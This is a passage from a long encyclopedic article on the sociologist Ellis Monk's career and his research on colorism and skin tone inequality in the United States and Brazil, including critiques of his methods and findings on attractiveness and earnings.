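# Ellis Monk: sociologist of skin tone and inequality

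## Education, university posts and honors

Ellis P. Monk Jr. is an American sociologist and a professor at Harvard University. He studies how inequality varies with skin tone, within racial groups as well as between them, chiefly in the United States and Brazil. Many people outside sociology know him for the Monk Skin Tone scale, a set of ten skin shades that Google released in May 2022 and that engineers now use to test image software and medical devices. The scale came fairly late in his career and grew out of years of survey research on whether two people who tick the same race box on a census form may lead quite different lives because one is darker than the other. Most American work on race had set that possibility aside.

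Colorism is unequal treatment based on skin tone and related features, such as hair. It can affect people of the same race differently. For example, a shop guard might follow a dark-skinned Black customer and ignore a light-skinned one. In an October 2018 interview for the Harvard Gazette's *New faculty* series, Monk said that people discriminate based on "gradational and continuous differences in skin tone" as well as race.

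Skin tone stratification is the resulting pattern, in which education, income, health and other outcomes vary with skin tone. Monk's doctoral dissertation, *Color, Bodily Capital, and Ethnoracial Division in the U.S. and Brazil* (2013), cited a 2007 finding by Goldsmith and colleagues on how far Black workers' pay fell short of white workers' pay. The shortfall was 34.5 percent for dark-skinned workers and 26.5 percent for those with medium skin tones, but for light-skinned workers it was small and statistically insignificant. A single average for all Black workers would hide these differences. The differences alone do not prove that today's employers discriminate by color, since darker-skinned workers may also have inherited less from parents whom earlier employers treated worse.

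An ethnoracial category is a broad label such as Black or White, which researchers usually take from people's own answers to a census question. In the November 2016 essay *What do we mean when we say race?*, Monk noted that Barack Obama, whose mixed ancestry is well known, marks himself Black on the U.S. census. That answer fits the "one-drop rule", the American convention that any known African ancestry makes a person Black. Brazil never developed such a rule. A Brazilian with a known African grandparent may not identify as Black on the census, and their neighbors may not see them as Black either.

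Bodily capital means physical traits that bring social advantage or disadvantage. Monk extended the existing term to visible features that people use to tell one another apart by race and color. He drew on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that education and reputation can work as capital, much as money does. In his dissertation, Monk treated skin tone and hair as symbolic capital, Bourdieu's name for qualities that win a person recognition from others. Whatever their qualifications, job applicants have bodily capital if an interviewer considers their hair "professional" and lack it if the interviewer considers it unkempt. Monk told the Harvard Gazette that his research on colorism was part of a larger agenda on bodily capital, which helps explain why he has also written about physical attractiveness.

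### Michigan and Berkeley

Monk grew up outside Detroit. His father had grown up under Jim Crow segregation, and the family often talked about race at home. Monk remembered hearing the names of the scholars Cornel West and Henry Louis Gates at the dinner table when he was about ten. He came to sociology through two courses he took toward the end of his second year at the University of Michigan, one on colonialism and one on race.

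Two Michigan teachers stand out in Monk's account to the Harvard Gazette. Michael Kennedy, now at Brown University, taught a graduate-level theory course that Monk took as an undergraduate. George Steinmetz kept, in effect, a separate, informal syllabus for him and gave him more to read during office hours. In his dissertation acknowledgments, Monk wrote that he would never have gone to graduate school without Steinmetz. He also thanked Karyn Lacy for her course on race and ethnicity, and Al Young Jr. for an independent study that helped settle Monk's interests.

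He went straight from Michigan to the University of California, Berkeley, already thinking of comparing the United States with Brazil, partly because his partner is Brazilian and he had experiences in both countries that he did not always find described in the research literature of either. He also pointed to the two countries' role as pillars of the transatlantic slave trade, and he considers them central to how people understand race anywhere.

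Monk received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2013. Loïc Wacquant chaired his dissertation committee, and the other members were Mike Hout and Evelyn Nakano Glenn. Monk credited Hout with much of his grounding in statistics, and called Cybelle Fox, who read drafts, an unofficial member of the committee. The dissertation's argument draws on Wacquant, who complained in 1997 that social scientists keep confusing everyday ideas of race with the concepts they need to analyze it. Monk opens the dissertation by making the same criticism of the American literature.

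### The dissertation and the articles that came from it

Monk's dissertation begins with a 1991 study that he argued had been neglected. Verna Keith and Cedric Herring used a national survey of Black Americans from 1979–80 to show that household income, education and occupational status varied with skin tone, even after they accounted for respondents' backgrounds and their parents' status. By Monk's reading, they had found nearly as much socioeconomic inequality by skin tone within the Black population as between Black and white Americans. Their article appeared in the *American Journal of Sociology*, one of the discipline's leading journals, and drew 21 citations in its first five years. Monk compared this with the 94 citations of an article on concentrated poverty that the same journal had published a year earlier. The difference could simply reflect the sizes of the two fields, but Monk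 also pointed to what was written about the study. The sociologist Joane Nagel, one of the few prominent authors to cite it, called differences of skin tone among Black Americans "rather unimportant" beside the boundary between Black and white.

Monk replied that Nagel had confused ancestry with color. The American boundary between Black and white rests on ancestry, through the one-drop rule, so a person who looks white can still count as Black. But strangers seldom know a person's ancestry, so they judge by skin, hair and facial features. A researcher who measures race only by category therefore leaves out much of what people respond to when they meet.

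To test this, he combined several nationally representative surveys from the two countries with 50 in-depth interviews in each. He studied only Black Americans in the United States but the whole population in Brazil, because he wanted to know whether skin tone sorts people within a single American category as strongly as it sorts Brazilians in general. He concluded that it does. He also compared the skin tone that survey interviewers assigned to respondents with the tone respondents reported themselves. Earlier researchers had called self-reports inferior, and he checked that assumption against health outcomes.

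The dissertation contains the first two parts of a larger study. Part I deals with concepts and intellectual history, and Part II with the surveys. Three of its chapters correspond closely, in title and subject, to the articles that made his name:

- Chapter II, "Skin Tone Stratification among Black Americans in the 21st Century", corresponds to the 2014 article "Skin Tone Stratification among Black Americans, 2001–2003".
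- Chapter III, on color, social distance, discrimination and health, corresponds to "The Cost of Color", which appeared in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 2015. "Social distance", meaning here how close Black respondents felt to Black people as a group, dropped out of the title on the way.
- Chapter V, "The Consequences of 'Race' and 'Color' in Brazil", corresponds to the 2016 article on Brazil, for which he used a 2010 survey whose interviewers had rated respondents' skin color.

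In his 2016 essay, Monk announced a book in progress, under contract with the University of Chicago Press and tentatively titled *Coloring Race: Ancestry, Appearance, and Inequality in the U.S. and Brazil*. The surveys had shown how much outcomes differ by color. The book would draw on the interviews to explain how skin color and hair produce those differences in families and schools, at work, in the criminal justice system and in dating.

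It is unclear whether the book has come out. Harvard University's *Ellis Monk*, the department's profile of him for 2026–27, mentions no book, and neither does Wikipedia's *Draft:Ellis Monk*, from March 2025, the longest available account of his career. Neither is a full bibliography, but both would be unlikely to omit a first book from a major university press, so it had probably not been published when the draft was written.

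### University posts

The exact dates of Monk's early posts come from that same draft and call for some caution, because a Wikipedia reviewer objected that much of it lacked adequate citations, and Wikipedia did not accept it as an article. For the appointments, however, the draft cites Monk's own CV, and other sources support their order.

According to Wikipedia's draft, Monk went from Berkeley to the University of Chicago, first as a postdoctoral scholar (2013–2015) and then as Neubauer Family Assistant Professor of Sociology (2015–2016). He moved to Princeton in 2016 as an assistant professor and stayed until 2018. His November 2016 essay lists that post and an affiliation with Princeton's Office of Population Research.

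Harvard hired Monk in 2018, again as an assistant professor. He first taught an undergraduate course on race and ethnicity that covered Japan, China and South Africa, and a graduate course on contemporary theory. David Williams, a pioneer of research on discrimination and health, was also at Harvard, and Monk has said that Williams's work inspired his own studies of health. In 1995 Williams and a co-author had suggested that darker-skinned Black Americans might face more discrimination and, as a result, more hypertension. In his dissertation, Monk set out to test that idea with survey data.

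According to the draft, Monk was promoted to associate professor in 2020 and held that rank until 2023. An undated author's note in Public Health Post's *Ellis Monk* confirms the rank but not the years. Harvard University now lists him as Professor of Sociology, on leave for 2026–27. Since 2022 he has also held a visiting research post at Google and an award from the National Institutes of Health.

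### Prizes

Most of Monk's honors come from the American Sociological Association, the discipline's main professional body in the United States. Its sections, groups of members who share a specialty, give their own prizes, so an article that crosses specialties can win several.

"The Cost of Color" received the 2016 Outstanding Recent Contribution in Social Psychology Award, according to the American Sociological Association's *Social Psychology Award Recipient History*. That prize goes to books as well as articles. In 2018 the paper won the Oliver Cromwell Cox Article Award, which the association's *Racial and Ethnic Minorities Award Recipient History* lists under anti-racist scholarship. In its 2013 call for nominations, the association described the Cox award as a prize for the best research article on race and ethnicity of the previous three years.

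His next prizewinning article was *Beholding inequality*, in which Monk, Esposito and Lee (2021) used nationally representative American data to ask whether the rewards of physical attractiveness differ by race, and by race and gender combined. In 2022 it earned an honorable mention for the Devah Pager Outstanding Article Award, an annual prize for a recent article nominated by a member of the American Sociological Association's section on inequality, poverty and mobility (American Sociological Association, *The Section on Inequality, Poverty and Mobility's Devah Pager Outstanding Article Award*). In 2023 it shared the Best Publication Award of the association's section on the body and embodiment with a book by Esra Sarioglu on women in Turkey (American Sociological Association, *Sociology of Body and Embodiment Award Recipient History*).

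Also in 2023, Monk won the Theory Prize from the American Sociological Association's theory section for "Inequality without Groups", a 2022 article in which he urged sociologists to study differences within social categories as closely as differences between them. The prize has alternated yearly between books and articles since 2018. The association's *The Theory Section's Edward Shils- James Coleman Prize for Best Graduate Student Paper* lists all the section's prizes, including this one.

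The only source for a few other honors is Wikipedia's draft article, which takes them from Monk's website. "Beholding Inequality" won the Distinguished Contribution to Scholarship Article Award from the American Sociological Association's section on race, gender and class. Wake Forest University, reporting an earlier winner, said the award recognizes significant contributions to the study of race, gender and class together. Other honors date from graduate school. Monk won three Herbert Blumer Prizes from Berkeley, two of them for papers whose titles match chapters of the dissertation, and received an honorable mention for the association's James E. Blackwell student paper award. The association's list of Blackwell awards does not include Monk, but it has no entries for 2010, 2012 or 2015, so the omission may be a gap in the record.

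Harvard University announced on June 8, 2026, that Monk had won the Lewis A. Coser Award for Theoretical Agenda-Setting, his most recent prize (*Ellis Monk awarded ASA Theory Section Award*, 2026). The theory section of the American Sociological Association gives the award to a mid-career sociologist whose work it expects to shape the field. It honors a body of work, while each of his earlier prizes went to a single article. Two of his teachers also won it, Steinmetz in 2007 and Wacquant in 2009.

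## Skin tone and inequality among Black Americans

Monk's central claim about the United States is that, on many outcomes, the gap between the lightest- and darkest-skinned Black Americans is about as wide as the gap between Black and white Americans, and sometimes wider. In *The Unceasing Significance of Colorism*, Monk (2021) wrote that inequalities by color "often rival or exceed" those between the two groups as a whole. He started from Keith and Herring's 1991 study, in which skin tone was linked to education, occupation and family income only among Black women. He wanted to know whether the pattern had lasted into the next century, and for whom.

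His essay traces the pattern to slavery. Owners favored lighter-skinned slaves, many of them born of white men's sexual violence, and more often gave them work in the house, where they had a better chance of learning to read or learning a trade. Lighter-skinned people also made up most of the free Black population. These advantages gave them a long head start at Emancipation, and they kept some of it by marrying one another. Attitudes favoring lighter skin also lasted. In 1977 Claud Anderson and Rue Cromwell reported that about 80 percent of the Black young people they surveyed thought most Black people found black beautiful, but the same group associated light brown skin with the smartest girl and boy and dark brown skin with the "dumbest" person.

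Most of Monk's own evidence comes from the National Survey of American Life. Between 2001 and 2003, researchers led by the University of Michigan interviewed 6,082 adults at home, including 3,570 African Americans and 891 non-Hispanic whites. Black interviewers rated the skin of Black respondents on a seven-point scale from very light to very dark, and respondents also rated themselves. About 42 percent of the U.S.-born Black respondents fell at the midpoint. Fewer than 3 percent, roughly 80 people, fell at each end, so estimates for the lightest and darkest respondents depend on few people or on a trend line drawn through everyone else. Monk limited his main analyses to the U.S.-born. Among Black immigrants of Caribbean descent, he found no significant differences by skin tone.

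### Schooling, income and marriage

Monk compares the education gap between the lightest- and darkest-skinned Black adults with the gap between white and Black adults. Among Black adults aged 25 to 44 in the National Survey of American Life, the lightest-skinned had 15.4 months more education than the darkest-skinned. In the 2005 National Health Interview Survey, white adults of the same ages averaged 10.2 months more than Black adults.

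The first number is about one and a half times the second, but it compares the two ends of the skin-tone scale, which usually differ more than the Black and white averages compared in the second. If schooling falls evenly from the lightest skin tone to the darkest, the 15.4-month gap is about two and a half months per step, and nearly three-quarters of Black respondents were within one step of the middle. On the same assumption, the lightest-skinned would have about eight months more schooling than the Black average, but still less than the white average. The comparison supports Monk's point that one average for Black adults hides a very wide spread, but it does not mean that skin tone matters as much as race for the schooling of a typical Black adult.

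The gap also narrows after controlling for background. Monk's 2014 article, *Skin tone stratification among black Americans, 2001-2003*, linked skin tone to education, household income and occupational status, and to the education and skin tone of respondents' spouses. In the dissertation chapter that preceded it, Monk used a five-point scale and controlled for age, sex, marriage, region and the mother's education. Each step darker was associated with 0.12 fewer years of school. He put the difference between the lightest and darkest respondents at more than half a year, but a five-point scale has only four steps, which add up to slightly less than half a year.

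Income fits the claim less well. The median household income of the darkest-skinned respondents was 72 percent of that of the lightest-skinned. The dissertation compares this with 2004, when the median Black family had 62 percent of the income of the median white family. The racial gap was therefore larger, even though the color gap compares only the darkest and lightest groups. With education, employment and marriage held constant, each step darker was associated with about 4 percent less household income. Bucca (2024), in *Colorism Revisited*, reports that the published article put the difference at 3 percent for each step on the seven-point scale.

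The results for work and marriage differed by gender. Among employed men with the same level of education, each step darker in skin tone was associated with 12 percent lower odds of having a professional or managerial job. Odds are the chance of having such a job divided by the chance of not having one. For a man with a 20 percent chance, one step darker would lower it to about 18 percent, and four steps to about 13 percent. Monk found no such link among women, the reverse of what Keith and Herring had found. He suggested that integration had brought Black workers into more contact with white employers, who may see dark-skinned men in particular as threatening.

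Among married women, each step lighter in skin tone was associated with a husband who had 0.21 more years of schooling, or about ten months across the whole scale, after controlling for the woman's own education and job. Skin tone did not predict whether people were married, and men's skin tone did not predict their wives' education. Monk interprets this as beauty working as capital, because women whose looks are closer to a European standard can marry men of higher status.

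### Discrimination and health

The 2014 results established differences but did not show what produced them. In *The Cost of Color*, Monk (2015) proposed discrimination as one way skin tone could affect health. Darker-skinned respondents reported more discrimination, and people who reported more discrimination had worse physical and mental health. A summary of the article in the sociology magazine *Contexts*, also titled *The Cost of Color*, adds that lighter-skinned respondents were less likely to have been diagnosed with hypertension.

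The darker respondents' skin was, the more discrimination they reported from whites. But both the lightest- and the darkest-skinned respondents reported more color discrimination from other Black people than those in the middle did. Colorism can therefore harm light-skinned people too, which a simple ranking from light to dark would miss.

Monk used this pattern to help explain why surveys often find that Black Americans have mental health as good as that of white Americans or better, despite lower incomes and more discrimination. Some researchers have concluded that Black Americans flourish in adversity. In *How skin color matters for the physical and mental health*, Monk (2015) argued that the good average comes from the large group in the middle of the skin tone scale. People at both ends had worse mental health than the Black average, at about the level of white Americans. This only partly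 explains the survey finding, since even the groups with the worst mental health were doing no worse than white Americans, who faced less discrimination.

The evidence for the proposed pathway also comes from respondents' own reports in a single survey. Discrimination may well damage health, but depressed people may also notice or remember more slights. In *Colorism and Physical Health* (2021), Monk returned to the question with a broader set of physical measures and compared color discrimination by Black people with color discrimination by others. Respondents who reported color discrimination from other Black people had worse physical health.

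Other researchers' findings are less consistent. Hargrove (2019), in *Light Privilege*, followed 1,680 Black adults over four waves of a heart-disease study. Darker-skinned women had worse health than lighter-skinned women, but there was no such difference among men. Neither income nor reported discrimination explained the gap in physical wear and tear among women, which does not fit easily with Monk's proposed explanation. Studies of skin color and blood pressure have een conflicting for longer. Borrell (2006), in *Self reported health, perceived racial discrimination, and skin color in African Americans*, reports that early studies linked darker skin to hypertension. Later studies found that the link faded after they allowed for social class, and one found it only among poorer people.

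In *Experiences of In-Group and Out-Group Skin Tone Discrimination*, based on 3,519 Black adults in the Jackson Heart Study, 73 percent said that their skin tone made no difference to how other Black people treated them, 14 percent said that it brought worse treatment, and 13 percent said better. When asked about treatment by non-Black people, 14 percent reported worse treatment and 25 percent better. These answers may understate colorism because people do not always know why others treat them as they do, but they suggest that most Black adults in the study did not experience it as a regular burden.

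### Arrest and incarceration

*The color of punishment* (Monk 2018) extended the argument to criminal justice, using data on 2,849 Black respondents from the same national survey. A third said they had been arrested, and 13 percent had spent time in prison or jail. Monk controlled for education, income, employment, region, drug use, childhood trouble with adults, and respondents' reports of crime and drugs in their neighborhoods.

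Each step darker then went with 14 percent higher odds of arrest, or 121 percent higher odds over the six steps from lightest to darkest. For someone with a 25 percent chance of arrest, that would mean a rise to about 42 percent, which is less than double. The pattern was strongest among men, whose estimated chance of ever having been arrested rose from 36 percent for the lightest-skinned to 66 percent for the darkest. The gap between Black and white men was 15 points. Monk calls this ten points smaller than the color gap, which would make the color gap 25 points rather than the 30 implied by the estimates for men, but either figure is well above 15.

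Each step darker in skin tone was associated with 13 percent higher odds of incarceration, and among men the estimated chance rose from 13 to 28 percent. But the difference between Black and white respondents was not statistically significant after Monk controlled for income, education and similar factors. He concluded that the racial disparity may be concentrated among darker-skinned Black people, and that a yes-or-no measure of race would miss this.

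That conclusion depends heavily on the white comparison group. The survey drew its white respondents largely from neighborhoods where at least a tenth of residents were Black, and it reached people at home, so it missed anyone then in prison. Monk cites an estimate that Black men are five to eight times as likely as white men to end up in prison. A doubling between light- and dark-skinned Black men looks modest by comparison. Unlike Monk's figures, the estimate does not adjust for income or education, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, it is hard to say that skin tone is as strongly associated with imprisonment nationwide as race is.

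Monk calls his results "suggestive" of bias. He had no information on the seriousness of the alleged offenses, and he accepts that disadvantages at school and work could lead to real differences in behavior. Findings from other studies conflict on whether darker skin is associated with a higher likelihood of arrest. Karletta White, using a survey of young adults, found 18 percent higher odds of arrest for each step darker in skin tone, close to Monk's figure. Amelia Branigan and colleagues, who measured skin with a light meter, found no comparable increase among Black respondents. Monk objected that they took their readings from the inner arm, while people judge one another by the face. *Race/Ethnicity, Perceived Skin Color, and the Likelihood of Adult Arrest* reports "some, albeit mixed, evidence" of a link.

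### Whether the effect of color had faded by 1988

Monk wrote the 2014 article partly to answer the sociologist Aaron Gullickson, who had argued that skin tone was coming to matter less. In *The Significance of Color Declines* (2005), Gullickson criticized three influential studies for measuring change by survey date, which groups people who grew up under segregation with people who grew up after it. He found that differences by tone had shrunk across the generations and, on most outcomes, had nearly vanished by the late 1980s. Among Black Americans born after 1953, tone no longer predicted education. The main exception was marriage, where lighter-skinned people still found higher-status spouses. Gullickson attributed the decline to integration, which gave more decisions to white gatekeepers, who paid less attention to shades of skin than Black gatekeepers had.

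The economists Arthur Goldsmith, Darrick Hamilton and William Darity rejected the conclusion because the sample was too small. The evidence came from a survey that interviewed the same people several times, and by the third round only fifteen light-skinned respondents remained, too few to say much about a trend. Monk agrees with them in the 2021 essay. The objection is sound for any result that relies on the later rounds, but it does not refute Gullickson's point about generations. Monk's own models pool adults aged 18 to 93, so a strong effect among older people could hide a weak one among the young.

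Monk's schooling figure is a better reply to Gullickson than either argument. Adults aged 25 to 44 in 2001–2003 were born between about 1957 and 1978, after Gullickson's cutoff, yet the lightest- and darkest-skinned among them still differed by 15.4 months of schooling. This raw gap doesn't account for family background, but it should not exist if skin tone had stopped predicting education for this generation.

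The evidence for people born later is less favorable to Monk. Bucca analyzed two national surveys of Americans born between the mid-1970s and 1984 and found no link among Black respondents between skin tone and having a college degree, even before adjusting for family background. A degree is a cruder measure than years of school, and a gap could persist at lower levels of schooling. Still, Gullickson may have described a real decline but dated it too early.

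### Present discrimination or inherited advantage

Inheritance could produce the same gaps without any present discrimination, since parents pass on both money and color. As a sign that inheritance matters, Monk compares two surveys that used the same skin color scale. About 18 percent of Black respondents were light-skinned in the survey of disadvantaged families, against nearly 45 percent in the survey of students at selective colleges. In his dissertation, he had argued that the gaps were not just a legacy of the past, since they remained after he controlled for the mother's education. By 2021 he gave inheritance more weight and described it as working together with present discrimination, since children may face the same bias their parents faced.

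Bucca argues that controlling for the mother's education cannot separate present-day effects of skin tone from inherited family advantages. Parents with equal education may differ in income and wealth, and surveys that record skin color seldom record both. The gap that remains after the usual controls may therefore still reflect inheritance. Controls can also push an estimate too low, but Bucca's simulations suggested that this is the lesser problem. When Bucca added parental income, welfare use and family structure to parental education, the results for Black Americans weakened. In one survey, each step lighter on a five-point scale had been associated with 9 percent higher personal earnings. After the adjustment, the association was still positive but no longer statistically significant. Bucca concluded that present-day effects of skin tone on Black Americans' education and income are small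 or absent, and that Black Americans instead face a general penalty for being Black.

Researchers use sibling studies to try to get around the problem. Full siblings share parents, a home and a family history but often differ in skin tone, so family background cannot easily explain why a darker sibling fares worse. Jessica Kizer found in 2017 that darker-skinned Black young adults had more arrests even in comparisons between siblings. Thomas Laidley and colleagues found in 2019 that the darker of two siblings was more likely to have hypertension, and they also considered whether the same genes might affect both skin and blood pressure. These results are the strongest observational evidence for a present effect.

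Sibling comparisons have settled little about skin tone's effect on education and earnings. Bucca's estimates were mostly small and uncertain, because only 86 Black respondents in one survey and 110 in the other had a sibling of a different shade. Siblings' skin tones differ so slightly that even small rating errors pull the estimates toward zero. Parents may also invest more in the darker child to make up for bias outside the home, or favor the lighter one.

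Experiments show more directly that bias exists, but they don't measure how much of the national gap it explains. In one, white participants hiring for an imaginary engineering firm preferred light-skinned Black applicants to darker ones. In another, white participants were less generous with disaster relief after seeing a dark-skinned victim of Hurricane Katrina. The evidence for present-day discrimination is fairly good for arrests and blood pressure, weak for schooling, and in between for earnings. Other economists have found that the wage gap between lighter- and darker-skinned Black workers widens with age, which a fixed advantage from childhood would not obviously produce.

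### Interviewer-rated and self-rated skin tone

The findings above all rely on ratings of skin tone, and the results can depend on who does the rating. In *The Cost of Color*, Monk found that respondents' ratings of their own skin tone predicted perceived discrimination better than interviewers' ratings did. He reported the same for health in his dissertation.

He explains this by treating self-rated tone as a measure of status as well as pigment. An interviewer sees a person only once, while that person has learned from a lifetime of reactions from relatives, teachers and strangers how dark others consider their skin. On this view, self-ratings do better because they reflect more of how people have been treated.

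The same result would appear if the influence ran the other way. Someone who has often felt mistreated may come to think of themselves as darker, or a low mood may affect a person's answers about skin, discrimination and health. Self-ratings would then predict self-reported troubles well without being a better measure of anything. In both explanations, treatment shapes how people see their skin, but they differ on whether that treatment was a response to color.

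One round of interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would record self-rated skin tone early in life and then track outcomes that do not depend on the respondent's outlook, such as measured blood pressure. If two people looked equally dark to an interviewer but the one with the darker self-rating later had higher blood pressure, a general tendency to answer negatively would be a less likely explanation, though earlier mistreatment could still have caused both the darker self-rating and the higher blood pressure.

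Some researchers suspect that interviewers see prosperous people as lighter, which would exaggerate the link between light skin and success. Bucca reduced this risk by using skin tone ratings made years before the income figures. Monk's arrest study used interviewers' ratings, so respondents' feelings about their own skin cannot explain its results. Interviewers might still rate someone as darker after learning of a criminal record, but Monk points out that there is little evidence of this.

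## Brazil and the case against relying on census categories

Monk had found wide differences by skin tone among Black Americans, who make up a single census category. In Brazil, he asked whether skin color and racial category were the same thing across a whole population. Scholars usually describe Brazil as a country that sorts people by color, yet nearly all the statistics on inequality there relied on the racial category people chose for themselves.

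Brazil and the United States both had large slave societies, and Brazil received millions more Africans. But the one-drop rule took hold only in the United States, while Brazilians came to classify each other mainly by appearance. In *The Shadow of the State*, a Paris talk preserved in a listener's notes, Monk (2018) illustrated the difference with two public figures. Walter White of the NAACP, the American civil rights organization, counted as Black, although he looked white enough to report on lynchings without much difficulty. Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist who became president of Brazil, said he had "a foot in the kitchen", meaning African ancestors, and identified as white.

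Brazilians also use several classification systems at once. The census offers *branco* (white), *pardo* (brown), *preto* (black), *amarelo* (Asian) and *indígena* (Indigenous), and about 99 percent of people choose one of the first three. Activists in the Black movement combine *pardo* and *preto* into a single category, *negro*. In daily life people use many finer terms, such as *moreno claro*, roughly "light brown".

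In the 1970s and 1980s the sociologists Carlos Hasenbalg and Nelson do Valle Silva used new national data to challenge the belief that class, not race, held darker Brazilians back. They too merged brown and black. In his dissertation, Monk called their work incredibly important but objected that the merger made Brazil look like a two-race society on the American model. He also found it ironic that American surveys had recorded skin tone for decades, while researchers in Brazil, the textbook case of a color continuum, had studied census categories and called them color.

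### Skin color and census category in the 2010 survey

"The Consequences of 'Race and Color' in Brazil" (2016) drew on one of the first national surveys that could separate race from color, the 2010 AmericasBarometer, part of a regular series of opinion surveys across the Americas. Interviewers matched the faces of 2,482 Brazilian adults to a palette of 11 skin tones, and respondents also chose a census category. In *Pigmentocracies*, Telles (2014) made a similar comparison for schooling in eight Latin American countries, out of the same concern that census categories might capture inequality poorly.

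Monk put both measures into the same statistical model. He reasoned that if one still predicted an outcome with the other held constant, the two measured different things.

The clearest result was for schooling. Among Brazilians aged 25 and over, the lightest-skinned had nearly two years more education than the darkest-skinned. In the Paris talk, Monk put this gap at 22.9 months. The gap was 7.9 months between people who called themselves white and those who called themselves black, and 4.3 months between whites and the combined *negro* category. Skin color and racial category each predicted schooling when used alone, even after he controlled for parents' occupation, but when he included both in the model, only skin color predicted it.

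The result for occupation is less secure. In his 2016 summary of the article, Monk wrote that skin color still predicted occupational status after he controlled for census category. In the dissertation version, each step darker on a five-point scale was associated with 10 percent higher odds of a lower-status job, but the association was no longer statistically significant after he controlled for census category. Neither skin color nor census category predicted whether people had a job.

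Household income was the exception. In the dissertation, skin color predicted it on its own, but the link almost disappeared once Monk added the division between whites and *negros*. People in the *negro* category had 29 percent lower odds than whites of being in a higher income bracket. Monk explained this with the Brazilian saying "money whitens". People take their class into account when they describe their race, so the category partly reflects the income it seems to predict. Demographers had found signs of this in earlier censuses, in which many Brazilians appeared to have switched from the black category to the brown one between 1950 and 1980.

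However, the dissertation's more detailed estimates fit that explanation poorly. When Monk kept brown and black separate and controlled for education, employment and region, people who called themselves black had about the same household income as whites, and only those who called themselves brown had less. If higher income simply led people to identify as whiter, the black category should have had the lowest income. Some better-off Brazilians may instead choose to call themselves black, and Monk said in Paris that education raises the probability of doing so. Kelly (2026), in *Reimagining “racial” stratification and inequality*, likewise notes that higher status does not consistently lead people in Latin America and the Caribbean to identify as whiter.

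### Whether a finer scale wins because it is finer

Part of Monk's result could come from the way he measured color. Like the American schooling gap, the 22.9-month figure compares the two ends of a scale, so it does not show that color matters three times as much as category. In his test with both measures, the finer color scale would predict better even if the census category were only a rough measure of skin color, because sorting people into three groups discards information. Monk would then have been wrong to treat color and category as different things.

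There are good reasons to think the palette's finer scale isn't the whole explanation. Monk got much the same results from the full 11-point palette as from a five-point version. In *The effects of skin tone, height, and gender on earnings*, an American study, three broad shade groups gave results consistent with those from a continuous scale. Household income is stronger evidence, because there the cruder census measure did better, which would be hard to explain if it were just a blurred version of skin color. This exception is therefore better support than Monk's main result for his claim that race and color differ.

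Monk is interested in where people draw socially important lines along the continuum of skin tone, not in precision for its own sake. When a listener in Paris asked why he did not measure skin tone as a full continuum, Monk said that researchers could use a spectrometer, but warned that machines might not register color as people see it. He cited a study in Puerto Rico in which people's perceptions of color predicted everyday racial classification and inequality, but machine readings did not.

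Kelly dealt with the problem more directly. Using surveys from Trinidad and Tobago between 2010 and 2023, Kelly split each person's skin rating into the average for their racial group and their difference from that average. That difference cannot simply stand in for the category. People darker than their group's average tended to have less schooling and fewer household amenities, and such color gaps appeared among Black, East Indian and mixed-race respondents. But in earlier research there, Kelly had found that race and shade explained inequality equally well, so Monk's ranking of the two measures in Brazil may not hold elsewhere.

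### Comparing the two countries

The dissertation also compared Brazilians with Black Americans. Before controlling for other factors, the gap in schooling between the lightest- and darkest-skinned people was nearly two years in Brazil and nearly one year among Black Americans. Skin color was about as strongly linked to both occupation and household income among Black Americans as in the whole Brazilian population, which is surprising because the American sample covered only one census category.

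Monk cautioned that the two surveys were not exactly comparable. American interviewers rated skin tone in words, while Brazilian interviewers used a color palette, so a one-step difference might not mean the same thing in both countries. In Paris the discussant, Daniel Sabbagh, asked whether color was any less a product of local history than racial categories. Monk accepted that people learn locally what a shade means, and said the data needed to compare scales across countries did not yet exist. The comparison is good evidence that color matters in both countries, but weaker evidence that it matters equally.

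Monk also disputed the idea of "Latin Americanization", associated with the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who argued that the United States was moving toward a hierarchy in which skin color would count for more. Monk replied that skin color had always counted there and that scholars had stopped studying it.

### The argument of "Inequality without Groups"

In *Inequality without Groups* (2022), Monk turned his work on colorism into a general criticism of how sociologists study inequality. Researchers usually treat each government category as a group and compare the averages. *Skin Tone, Colorism, and the Limits of Census Categories* lists the assumptions behind this practice: people either belong to a category or do not, they declare their own membership, all members belong equally, and differences among them do not matter much. Governments like such categories because bureaucracies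 can handle sharp lines more easily than gradations. The categories also tend to follow the divisions along which people have mobilized politically.

These assumptions match the classical theory of categories, which goes back to Aristotle. On that theory, a category has a definition, and anything that meets it is a full member. A triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, and no triangle is more of a triangle than another. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that many concepts do not work this way. Games, for example, resemble one another in overlapping ways but have no one feature in common. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch later showed that people treat some members of a category as more typical than others. Most people asked to name a bird think of a robin well before a penguin.

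Monk applied this to how people see one another. Strangers use visible cues to place a person in a racial category. The more typical of that category the person looks, the more strongly its stereotypes are likely to affect how others treat them. So two people who tick the same box can have quite different experiences, and a researcher who compares only category averages may attribute an effect to the whole category when it falls mainly on some of its members.

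Monk calls his alternative the infracategorical model of inequality, "infra" meaning below or within. He asks researchers to measure three things besides category membership: the cues people use to categorize others, the subcategories they recognize, and how typical of a category a person seems. He also gives the body a central place in the model, through the concept of bodily capital, and asks researchers to take inequalities within groups about as seriously as those between them.

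The same cue can have different effects in different categories. In Paris, Monk cited research by Neil Hester and Kurt Gray, who found that being tall was associated with more police stops for Black men and fewer for white men. Researchers who studied height without considering race could miss both effects.

The psychology makes it plausible that people discriminate by degree, but it does not show how much of today's inequality results from this. A law that segregates everyone with known African ancestry harms light- and dark-skinned people alike, and the losses can pass to their children. Monk allows for this to some extent, since he considers his model more important now that formal exclusion by category has declined.

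### Physical attractiveness and earnings

Attractiveness is a good test of the model because no census records it and few people organize politically around it. In "Beholding Inequality" (2021), Monk and colleagues asked whether attractiveness pays equally well for people of different races and genders. They used the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent to Adult Health (Add Health), which began in 1994 with American pupils in grades 7 to 12 and followed them through four waves of interviews up to 2008, when they were roughly 24 to 32 years old. Interviewers rated each person's attractiveness in every wave, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score for each of 6,090 white, Black and Hispanic workers.

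They then compared the predicted earnings of people at the 5th percentile of the attractiveness scale with those of people at the 95th, controlling for factors such as age, education and marital status.

| Group | Earnings of the least attractive for each dollar earned by the most attractive |
|---|---|
| White men | 88 cents |
| White women | 83 cents |
| Hispanic women | 80 cents |
| Hispanic men | 78 cents |
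| Black women | 63 cents |
| Black men | 61 cents |

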